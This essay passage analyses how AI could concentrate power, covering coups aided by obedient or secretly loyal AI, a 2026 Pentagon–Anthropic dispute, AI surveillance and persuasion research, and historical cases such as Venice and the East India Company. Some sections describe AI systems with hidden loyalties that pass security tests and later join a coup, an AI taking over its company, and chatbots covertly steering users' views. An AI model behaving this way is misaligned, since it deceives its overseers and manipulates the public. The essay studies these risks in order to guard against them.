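Cotra worries that if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months would become a much larger gap in ability. The leading company might end up with AI that neither governments nor its competitors could defend against, and might use it to design advanced weapons in private. Her argument assumes that the lead would still be a few months long after research accelerates. Kokotajlo's correction gives a reason to doubt this as long as most progress is public, but less reason if the leading companies all stop publishing. Cotra says that the outcome depends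 heavily on the speed of takeoff. Without a great acceleration, a lead of a few months would amount to only a few months of ordinary progress.

She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party verifying that they do. This would make hoarding much harder. But it would also force companies to sell models they consider too dangerous to release, so it can't be a complete answer while such models exist.

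An internal model does not immediately give its developer military power, because turning a design into a weapon requires factories, tests and trained units, all of which take time. Cyberattacks are the main exception, since they need little besides computers. An assessor judging how much a hidden lead matters would therefore want to know what the developer is using its best model for and whether any government has access to it.

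According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery", but never fighting it. He usually imagined this happening after the company's own AI had taken over the company. Small groups have often gained control of large organisations, and a group that gains control of a state also gains control of its army.

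### Who could refuse an order

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in a Forethought report titled *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI that can do all their work would allow a very small group, or one person, to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes this as a serious threat even in established democracies.

The report gives three reasons:

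- **Open loyalty.** Leaders of a state or an army could replace people with AI systems that obey them personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems built to serve him while they appear to serve the customer. Military robots might pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. One generation of AI could pass the hidden loyalty on to the next without any other human knowing.
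- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives could keep for themselves AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top experts in the areas that matter for seizing power. Such AI need not be able to do everything, and it could exist alongside ordinary economic growth. Exclusive access to AI gives a group the most power when that group is far ahead, so it fits a sudden takeoff best. Open loyalty requires no lead and no secrecy, so it is the most relevant of the three for the smooth path.

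Replacing people with machines that always obey makes an unlawful order more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that everybody obeys is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If machines replace 50 of them, the chance rises to 8%. It reaches 60% when ten people are left and 100% when none are.

Real soldiers watch what others do before they decide, and a commander can often find someone else to carry out an order. Both make the real odds worse for the resisters. The pattern is still useful, because the first fifty replacements add only about seven percentage points to the chance of total obedience, while the last ten add forty. An army could automate for years with little visible loss of protection and then lose most of it after a few more purchases.

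Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard against the misuse of force. Every military coup so far has had soldiers who went along with it, and even governments that needed mass armies have not reliably respected their soldiers' rights. A machine could in principle refuse to fire on a crowd more dependably than a frightened conscript. Cotra proposes that developers train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise.

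Control of armed drones depends largely on who can change which orders they refuse. A general who wants obedience from a thousand officers has to persuade or replace many of them. If a thousand drones run on the same model, one update changes them all, and they will probably all obey or all refuse. An assessment of how many officers or machines could independently refuse an order should therefore count these drones as closer to one officer than to a thousand.

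### How routine purchases could get there

All of this could happen without anyone planning it. An air base might replace its night guards with drones because the guards are expensive. A headquarters might buy software that summarises intelligence, then software that drafts orders, until it no longer employs the staff officers who did both. Each purchase has a sensible justification, and the officer who approves it has no reason to ask how many people in the whole army could still refuse an order. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is stronger in armies than in most organisations, because an army that falls behind can lose a war.

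Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition may well push them to use such weapons before proper safeguards exist. A strong president or prime minister could then press for systems that put their own commands above the law. After a coup, the same systems could replace striking workers and even the supporters who helped the new ruler take power.

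They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This protects well against secret loyalty, because one company's hidden instructions would not control every system. It protects much less against open loyalty. Hadshar has pointed out that a head of state could buy obedient systems from several competing suppliers, and that the number of suppliers makes no difference if all the contracts give him the same authority.

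An assessor should therefore read the contracts and establish who can change a system's instructions, and whether that takes more than one person's consent. The assessor should also list the people who stand between an order and the use of force, and find out whether they could stop a machine or only object to what it does. The list is worth redoing every year, because a single purchase rarely changes it much but the changes can add up.

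### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) and Anthropic publicly fought over who sets the limits on military AI. The Department had begun using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

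Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department in January to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

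According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The legal blog Notice & Comment notes that the Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but instead used a rarely invoked law.

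Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two laws. A judge in California called the government's record "slim" and set aside one of the designations on 27 August. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which the Department had made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains.

The Department argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and might make its software stop working. It cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and said that it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't keep using old versions forever. The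 judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was about sabotage and deception, and that openly enforcing a contract was neither. She warned that the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department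 of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November, and the designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

The Department has a serious argument that if a company can decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out, a few executives hold a share of military power that nobody voted to give them. The majority's worry that a supplier can change a military system by retraining it also resembles Forethought's worry about secret loyalty, though nobody accused Anthropic of hiding anything.

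The two uses that Anthropic refused to permit are unusually important for the concentration of power. Autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who might disobey, and mass surveillance can expose people who might organise against a government. Terms that allow "any lawful use" leave both to the law, which in practice the executive interprets first, often in secret. If Congress legislated limits on either use, they would bind the Department and every supplier, and no company would have to refuse. Until then, a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks, and it is a weak one because the Department was able to remove Claude and turn to other suppliers.

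The dispute also shows that a change of this kind looks little like a coup. It began with a directive on contract language and would not have shown up in any economic statistic. People did notice it, however. According to Clearinghouse, those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included 149 former judges, a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

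Military use of AI is spreading. In the month of the ruling, Defense One described the Maven Smart System, which helps soldiers analyse data and choose targets, as becoming the Pentagon's "everything app". It also reported that Russia was using American-built AI to make killer drones and attack computer networks, which suggests that a lead in developing models doesn't stop others from using those models militarily. No country has yet replaced its soldiers with machines. Systems like Maven mostly support people who could still refuse orders, although an officer who relies on a machine for the facts may have fewer occasions to do so.

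### How likely is control by a very small group?

The most detailed recent estimates are in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous contributor to Forethought's newsletter in November. The post puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points. Heads of government play a part in most of the total. In the post's ranking, the likeliest routes are that an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and that a democracy's leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies.

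These estimates are conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on people having solved the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. If there were a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the overall chance that a few people take control would be 11.5% plus the risk contributed by futures where at least one condition fails. The estimates are one person's judgement, combining gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings, and their ranges are wide.

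The estimates are even less informative about the smooth path, where AI might never become superintelligent. Control over the whole future is also a far more extreme outcome than a dangerous concentration of power.

The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages, because the reason for it doesn't depend on superintelligence. According to nonplus, a company's own government could notice the company's growing power and put an end to it. The Anthropic dispute supports the claim that a government could act, since the US government moved against a leading developer within days of a refusal. If companies keep their best models to themselves, it is less certain that a government would notice their growing power. A government that depends on a company for tax revenue or weapons may also hesitate to act against it.

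This obstacle disappears when the head of government and the company are partners. The government can then protect the partnership by using its power to punish suppliers against any competitor that refuses to cooperate. Courts, legislators and officers would have to stop the partners, and they would first need to find out what the two had agreed.

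## Assessing surveillance and control of information

People who want to stop a ruler have to learn what the ruler is doing and find others willing to help. Surveillance makes it dangerous to look for help, and control of information can keep people from learning that there is anything to oppose. Both have traditionally needed large staffs, and AI can do much of the work of these staffs even if economic growth does not change.

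### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Governments can collect far more messages than their staff could read. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research on how organisations increasingly automate large-scale monitoring that once took a lot of human labour.

If the 10 million people in a country each send 30 messages a day, they send 300 million in total. If it takes a person one minute to read a message and judge whether the sender is organising opposition, reading them all would occupy 625,000 people, or one in sixteen inhabitants, for eight hours a day.

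Prices from other kinds of work give a rough idea of the cost of surveillance. Crowdworkers for *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) judged whether "they" meant one person or several, at $40.98 per 100 examples. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts the cost of using a model to compare research proposals at $0.0046 per pair.

| | People read everything | A machine reads everything |
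|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | 41 cents | 0.46 cents |
| Cost per day | $123 million | $1.4 million |
| Cost per year | $45 billion | $500 million |
| Human readers needed | 625,000 | 6,250 if they check 1% of messages, 63 if they check 0.01% |

At these prices, the machine is 89 times cheaper, not counting the cost of paying people to check its results. The gap could be wider, because most messages are much shorter than two research proposals. It could be narrower, because *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* says that AI companies sell their services at a considerable loss. Even if the true cost were ten times the price, the machine would be almost nine times cheaper.

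The number of readers matters more than the cost. Among 625,000 readers, many would have friends or relatives under surveillance, and some would warn them, leak what they saw or choose not to report it, whereas a ruler can choose 63 readers for their loyalty.

False alarms limit how useful the machine is. Suppose that 300 of the day's 300 million messages are about organising opposition, and that the machine wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce three million false alarms, or 10,000 for every real case. A government that had to prove its accusations in court would find the machine nearly useless, but the errors would matter less to one content to question or frighten people. Many people would also write more carefully once they knew that a machine was reading their messages.

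### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses a global database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, political demands and threats. It also examines almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. Finally, it tracks the software that 7,837 such firms registered with the government, and their exports.

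Security agencies bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), facial recognition purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

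It is harder to tell whether facial recognition reduced unrest, because the places that bought it were often the ones with the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials cannot control. They used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather variables, the conditions that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

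A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI that police had bought reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The same increase in AI and cameras combined reduced it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services didn't either, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect better-run local governments.

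The firms that won the contracts benefited too. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract in a similar place came from another kind of agency, which is a large difference because few firms in the industry export. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that competitors without contracts lost out. They conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, because unrest leads the government to buy AI, its purchases improve the technology, and better technology helps it keep control.

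Some of these results are firmer than others. The estimate that facial recognition weakened the effect of the weather by a quarter is statistically significant with some sets of controls but narrowly misses significance with others. The researchers also inferred political motives from the timing of contracts and relied on news reports of unrest. They don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. China's security agencies already faced few outside checks, so the results may not apply to countries where courts can forbid such purchases.

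Still, this is evidence that AI can help a government suppress protest, even with technology much less capable than today's. It happened through thousands of ordinary contracts over seven years, without any dramatic decision.

### What chatbots can persuade people of

A government or company might also use AI to change people's minds. Two large studies published in 2025 showed that a short conversation with a chatbot can do this.

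The first paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

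Persuasiveness depended less on model size than many people had feared. Training with ten times as much computing power added only 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o, so persuasive AI is unlikely to be limited to a few companies. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence also worked well, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

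In the second study, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a researcher's summary of the study. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

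Follow-up studies in 2026 looked at behaviour and at human competitors. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

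*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models were more persuasive, even after the debaters had practised against them. Their advantage seems to come from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and they did no better than the coached debaters when limited to human speed and length. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

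In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

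| Experiment | People | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, political opinions | 76,977 | up to 11.8 points | 36–42% of it after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, signing petitions | 14,779 in two experiments | 12.8 and 19.7 points | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI against human experts | 6,923 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
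| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | 3,160 in the whole experiment | 21 points | – |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion | as above | 1 point | – |

The points measure different things. The figures from Velez and colleagues are for how many people would vote for a basic income of $1,500 a month, while the opinion studies measure movement along a scale. But the contrast within the field experiment is clear, and the one-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero. (On a more sensitive measure, the hidden persuasion did have a small but detectable effect.)

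The hidden campaign failed partly because users' conversations seldom gave the chatbot a chance to make its argument. Four in ten users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that encouraged them to discuss the economy. Those who encountered it changed their minds very little. Users also rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although they used it as much as other participants used theirs.

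A one-point effect could still decide a close election. If half of all voters used the same assistant and it moved one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by one percentage point. But that much influence is far from control over what a country believes. Linch (*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, 2026) expects AI to surpass the best human persuaders fairly soon, but agrees that the laboratory results have mostly not affected the real world so far.

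### Assistants that decide what people see

An AI assistant's owner can influence people through choices that affect which sources the assistant consults and which subjects it avoids, without having to win any arguments. These choices can matter whenever someone asks what happened in parliament today or whether a rumour is true. Newspaper owners have always made similar choices, but anyone can buy the same newspaper and check what it printed. An assistant's answers are harder to check because they are private and may differ from one user to the next.

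A chatbot's owner can change its answers very quickly. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. People noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. An instruction to leave something out would have been much harder to notice.

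Governments can limit what AI systems tell users. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state. The rules are public, but a user who gets a vague answer about a protest still can't tell what is missing.

Assistants also help people make their own case. In their study of human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could gain power even if everyone had equal access to the best models, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose two campaigns are fighting over a law to break up large AI companies. If the leading assistants write excellent speeches for one side and cautious, heavily qualified ones for the other, their owners have influenced the debate without contacting voters.

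The field experiment doesn't show how large such effects might be. Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could slip in arguments about one policy, but not the effects of a chatbot omitting facts for years. They acknowledge that biased sources, or training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, could have larger effects.

For now, few people seem to rely on assistants for politics. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and less than 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. An owner who controlled all those answers would still compete with television, newspapers, social media and friends. The danger would grow if assistants replaced these other sources.

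### Rival assistants and tools for citizens

Competition offers some protection, because a user who distrusts one assistant can ask another. The users in the field experiment became less willing to keep using the biased chatbot, so manipulation can also drive customers away. But a user has to suspect something before comparing answers, and few companies develop leading models. Competition also offers little protection against a government that imposes the same rule on all of them.

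Open-weight models help more in that case, because nobody can secretly change a copy that runs on someone's own computer. The copy does keep whatever bias its developer trained into it.

AI can also make citizens better informed and better organised. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, more than ten times the effect of their hidden campaign. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich lobby. The petition experiments are especially encouraging for organisers, who often need to get supporters to act.

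These benefits depend partly on the people who control the models. In the contest with human experts, participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. If users can't judge accuracy, they have to trust whoever built the assistant. An activist who plans a campaign with an AI service also leaves a record of the plan, which a government may be able to obtain and have AI read. So citizens gain least from these tools where the law doesn't limit surveillance, which is where they need them most.

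On present evidence, surveillance is a more pressing danger than mass persuasion through chatbots. Surveillance has a measured effect on protest, and it works whether or not people trust AI. Mass persuasion seems to have little effect outside experiments. Control over what AI assistants leave out of their answers could matter more than either, but nobody has measured it well.

### Changes that would cause no scandal

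The Grok episode attracted attention because it was sudden and absurd. Other changes could give a few people as much control without a comparable moment of discovery:

- A police force buys software to search recordings and messages that it already holds. It collects nothing new, so nobody has to ask parliament for new powers.
- An intelligence agency stops replacing the analysts who retire. Each year, fewer people know whom the agency is watching and could object.
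- Phones, schools and government offices adopt an assistant as the default way to look things up, and people gradually stop opening the original sources.
- A developer adjusts which sources its model relies on and which questions it declines. Each new version differs only slightly from the last, but the tenth may differ a great deal from the first.

Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for answers that have become more political. This should work well for detecting arguments that an owner has added. To find omissions, auditors would also need to use a list of events compiled without the chatbot's help and compare each new version of the chatbot with much older versions as well as the one it replaced.

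## Comparing with history: cases of power concentrating under slow growth

Small legal steps have concentrated power many times in economies that grew slowly or hardly at all. In Venice, the richest families made seats in parliament hereditary through a series of votes between 1297 and 1323. In India, a British trading company gradually became a government through treaties and wars. For each case, we can ask how fast output grew, whose share rose and by how much, which checks existed and what effect they had, and whether anyone reversed the concentration.

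### Britain in the world economy, 1750 to 1900

Britain's economy did not grow explosively during the Industrial Revolution. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) puts growth at 0.7% a year between 1700 and 1760, 1.6% between 1800 and 1830, and 2.4% at its fastest, between 1830 and 1873. Compounding the paper's figures from 1750 to 1900 gives an average of 1.7% a year, enough to multiply output by about twelve. Historians used to think growth was faster, but even a standard estimate from the early 1980s, 2.7% a year for 1801 to 1830, would be ordinary for a decade today.

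Growth was slow partly because the famous inventions changed only a small part of the economy. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of British workers in 1851. Steam power added 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after James Watt patented his engine.

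Britain's place in the world changed much faster than you would expect from its growth rate. The table gives percentage shares of world manufacturing output from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
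| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Britain's share of world manufacturing output rose from 4.3% to 19.9% in the sixty years after 1800. In the worked example, the group's share of all income rises from 5% to 20% in twenty years, about three times as fast. The comparison is loose because Britain's figures cover only manufacturing, not all income.

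No institution could have told Britain to stop. Its lead ended because other countries learned to do the same things, and by 1900 the United States had overtaken it. This is good evidence for the view that rivals catch up, but it didn't help China and South Asia, whose combined share fell from 57% to 8% and kept falling while Britain's rivals caught up.

Europe also extended its military power without a burst of growth. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman reports that Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914, and he rejects the Industrial Revolution as the explanation. The timing partly supports him, since Europeans already controlled about 35% of the world's land by 1800, counting former colonies such as the United States, when steam hardly mattered even in Britain. According to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman's explanation is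 that Europeans had advanced gunpowder technology further than anyone else.

But more than half of the conquest came after 1800, in little more than a century, and steamships, railways and factory-made rifles surely helped. It is safer to conclude that a lead in weapons can bring enormous power long before it shows up in economic output, and that industry then speeds up the gain in power.

The East India Company is a case of power in a few hands. The earlier examples are not, because a country's share of manufacturing or territory belongs in some sense to millions of people.

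### The East India Company

In 1750 the East India Company was a trading business with a few fortified ports in India and enough soldiers to guard them. It had a monopoly on British trade with Asia, and 24 directors in London ran it for its shareholders. In 1757 one of its officers, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after secretly promising the throne to one of the ruler's commanders. In 1765, after another victory, the Company obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, home to some 20 million people.

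Before the Company collected taxes in India, it shipped silver there to pay for cloth. The tax revenue let it buy the cloth and spend the rest on soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. Its army grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to more than 150,000 in 1805. The British economy was growing at 0.9% a year when this expansion began, and its growth stayed below 2.5% a year throughout.

Parliament had the power to restrain the Company, because the Company's charter came up for renewal, but it also had reasons not to. From 1767 the Company paid the government £400,000 a year, many members of parliament owned its shares, and men who had made fortunes in India came home and bought seats. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people, and perhaps several million, but prompted little action in London. Parliament acted after the Company ran short of money in a financial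 crisis in 1772 and had to ask the government for a loan. It attached conditions to the loan in 1773 and put ministers in charge of supervising Indian policy in 1784. It ended the Company's trade monopolies in 1813 and 1833. In 1858, after many of the Company's Indian soldiers had rebelled, Parliament took over the government of India.

It took 27 years from Plassey to establish real supervision of the Company, and a century to remove it from power. Even then, rule passed from the Company's directors to British ministers, and Indians didn't get to choose their own government until after independence in 1947. The British checks did eventually work, but they benefited the British state, which had its own reasons to want control. A government that restrains an AI company might likewise do so in its own interests rather than the public's.

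### British wages and profits

People who fear that AI will enrich owners at the expense of workers usually cite early nineteenth-century Britain as a precedent. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in a book published in 1845. But over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%.

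In Allen's explanation, new machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved much of their profits and invested them in more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages rose along with productivity. Others put more weight on bad luck and bad policy, such as poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

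Crafts disputes the facts themselves. He calculates that Allen's own sources imply a rise in output per worker of 39%, and that newer data give about 38%. His more important objection is about prices. Labour's share of income is total wages divided by the value of total output:

labour share = (w × L) / (p × Y) = (w / p) / (Y / L),

where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, Y output and p the price of what the economy produces. Allen had to divide wages by the cost of living, because nobody had yet published suitable figures for p. The two prices behaved differently. Workers spent much of their money on food, while British factories were turning out ever cheaper cloth.

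By Crafts's figures, output per worker was 43.9% higher in 1840 than in 1770. Wages were 27.1% higher when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but 39.8% higher when adjusted for the prices of what the economy produced. Labour's share was 61% in 1770, so the correct formula, which uses the second wage figure, gives 61 × 139.8 / 143.9, or 59%, in 1840. Using the cost of living instead would give 54%. The wrong price index therefore adds about five points to the measured fall in labour's share, and anyone measuring it today could make the same mistake.

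Crafts and Allen agree that the owners of capital gained a great deal between 1770 and 1860. Capital's share of income rose from 17% to 31% in Crafts's figures and from 22% to 47% in Allen's. They disagree about who lost. Crafts finds that it was mainly landowners, whose rents fell from 22% to under 9% of income, so money moved from the old rich to the new rich. He concludes that economists who want a precedent for AI destroying labour's share "must look elsewhere". His data are better than Allen's, and the case for a long fall in labour's share now looks weak.

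Some workers can be ruined even when labour's overall share of income is stable. Machine-spun yarn created work for handloom weavers, whose number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1850 their number had fallen to 43,000. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, but was back at 75 by 1830.

The vote widened later, in stages. Reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884 brought the electorate to around 60% of adult men. Almost all men could vote from 1918, and women could vote on equal terms from 1928. Wages had begun to catch up around 1840, when hardly any workers could vote, so their votes can't explain the change. If Allen is right about the cause, the change came from the economy itself, which is reassuring only if the same mechanism would operate again.

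### How Venice closed its ruling class

Venice is the best-documented case of a parliament voting to shut out newcomers. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler compiled the names of 8,178 members elected to Venice's Great Council between 1261 and 1296 and followed their families for three centuries.

At first, trade had spread power. It made many merchants rich, and they used their influence to end the doge's practice of handing his office to a relative in 1032 and to set up the parliament in 1172. A contract called the *colleganza* let people without money take part. One merchant stayed home and supplied the capital, another sailed with the goods, and they split the profit.

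The same openness threatened the families already at the top. Between the early 1260s and the mid-1290s, 50 new families entered the council and came to hold 13% of its seats, while 47 of the original 162 families lost all of theirs. Some of the older families proposed ways to secure their position. Four motions failed between 1286 and 1296, and a fifth passed in February 1297. It gave automatic re-election to anyone who had served in the previous four years, if approved by 12 members of a committee of forty that powerful old families controlled. The council stopped electing new members in 1319, and from 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could join.

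In 1300 a commoner called Boccono led an armed group into the council chamber, but someone had overheard the plan, and the authorities executed Boccono that night. An uprising in 1310 nearly succeeded, but a storm and a defector ruined it. Puga and Trefler see both revolts as reactions to the closure, though some historians attribute them to personal grudges or rivalry between clans. The council responded to the 1310 uprising by creating the Council of Ten, a security body that was not accountable to parliament and had its own police force by 1319.

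The elite also won over the people most likely to cause trouble by giving them seats on the council. Of the 257 families there in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. The council more than doubled in size, from 415 members to around 950. Turnover is a better measure of the concentration of power than the council's size, which would have suggested that Venice was becoming more democratic. The rate at which families dropped out of the council fell from 1.2% a year to 0.14%.

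Economic privileges followed within a year. A law of 1324 excluded poor traders by forbidding merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. The state also began to auction voyages on its galleys to nobles only. Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving *colleganza* contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, and one of the 34 after that. The sample is small, but one notary worked both before and after 1324, and commoners' participation in his contracts fell from 16% to 3%. Commoners could still trade on less profitable routes.

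The Venetian elite kept shrinking for two hundred years. Between 1495 and 1529, thirty people from 17 families owned 38% of the shares in the galley voyages. Most families admitted to the Great Council during its closure never took part in this trade, and many nobles became poor. The council reserved government jobs for poor nobles, partly to prevent another revolt. No movement inside Venice undid the closure, which lasted until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797.

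Nobody has reliable figures for Venetian growth, but no medieval economy grew at close to modern rates for long. Venice also stayed rich, though by the middle of the sixteenth century industry had overtaken shipping as its main source of income. An observer who looked only at the city's prosperity would have seen little wrong.

### Railways and Standard Oil

Zuckerman's *AI’s railroad to corruption*, published in *Prospect* in November 2026, compares AI companies with the American railways. He takes his figures from the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who expects the United States to spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centres between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of output a year. Railway building took 2.24% a year between 1870 and 1890. But the AI forecast covers eight years, and the railway boom lasted twenty. In total, the railways cost about 45% of a year's output and the data centres would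 cost 29%, so AI spending would have to continue at this pace for another four years to match them.

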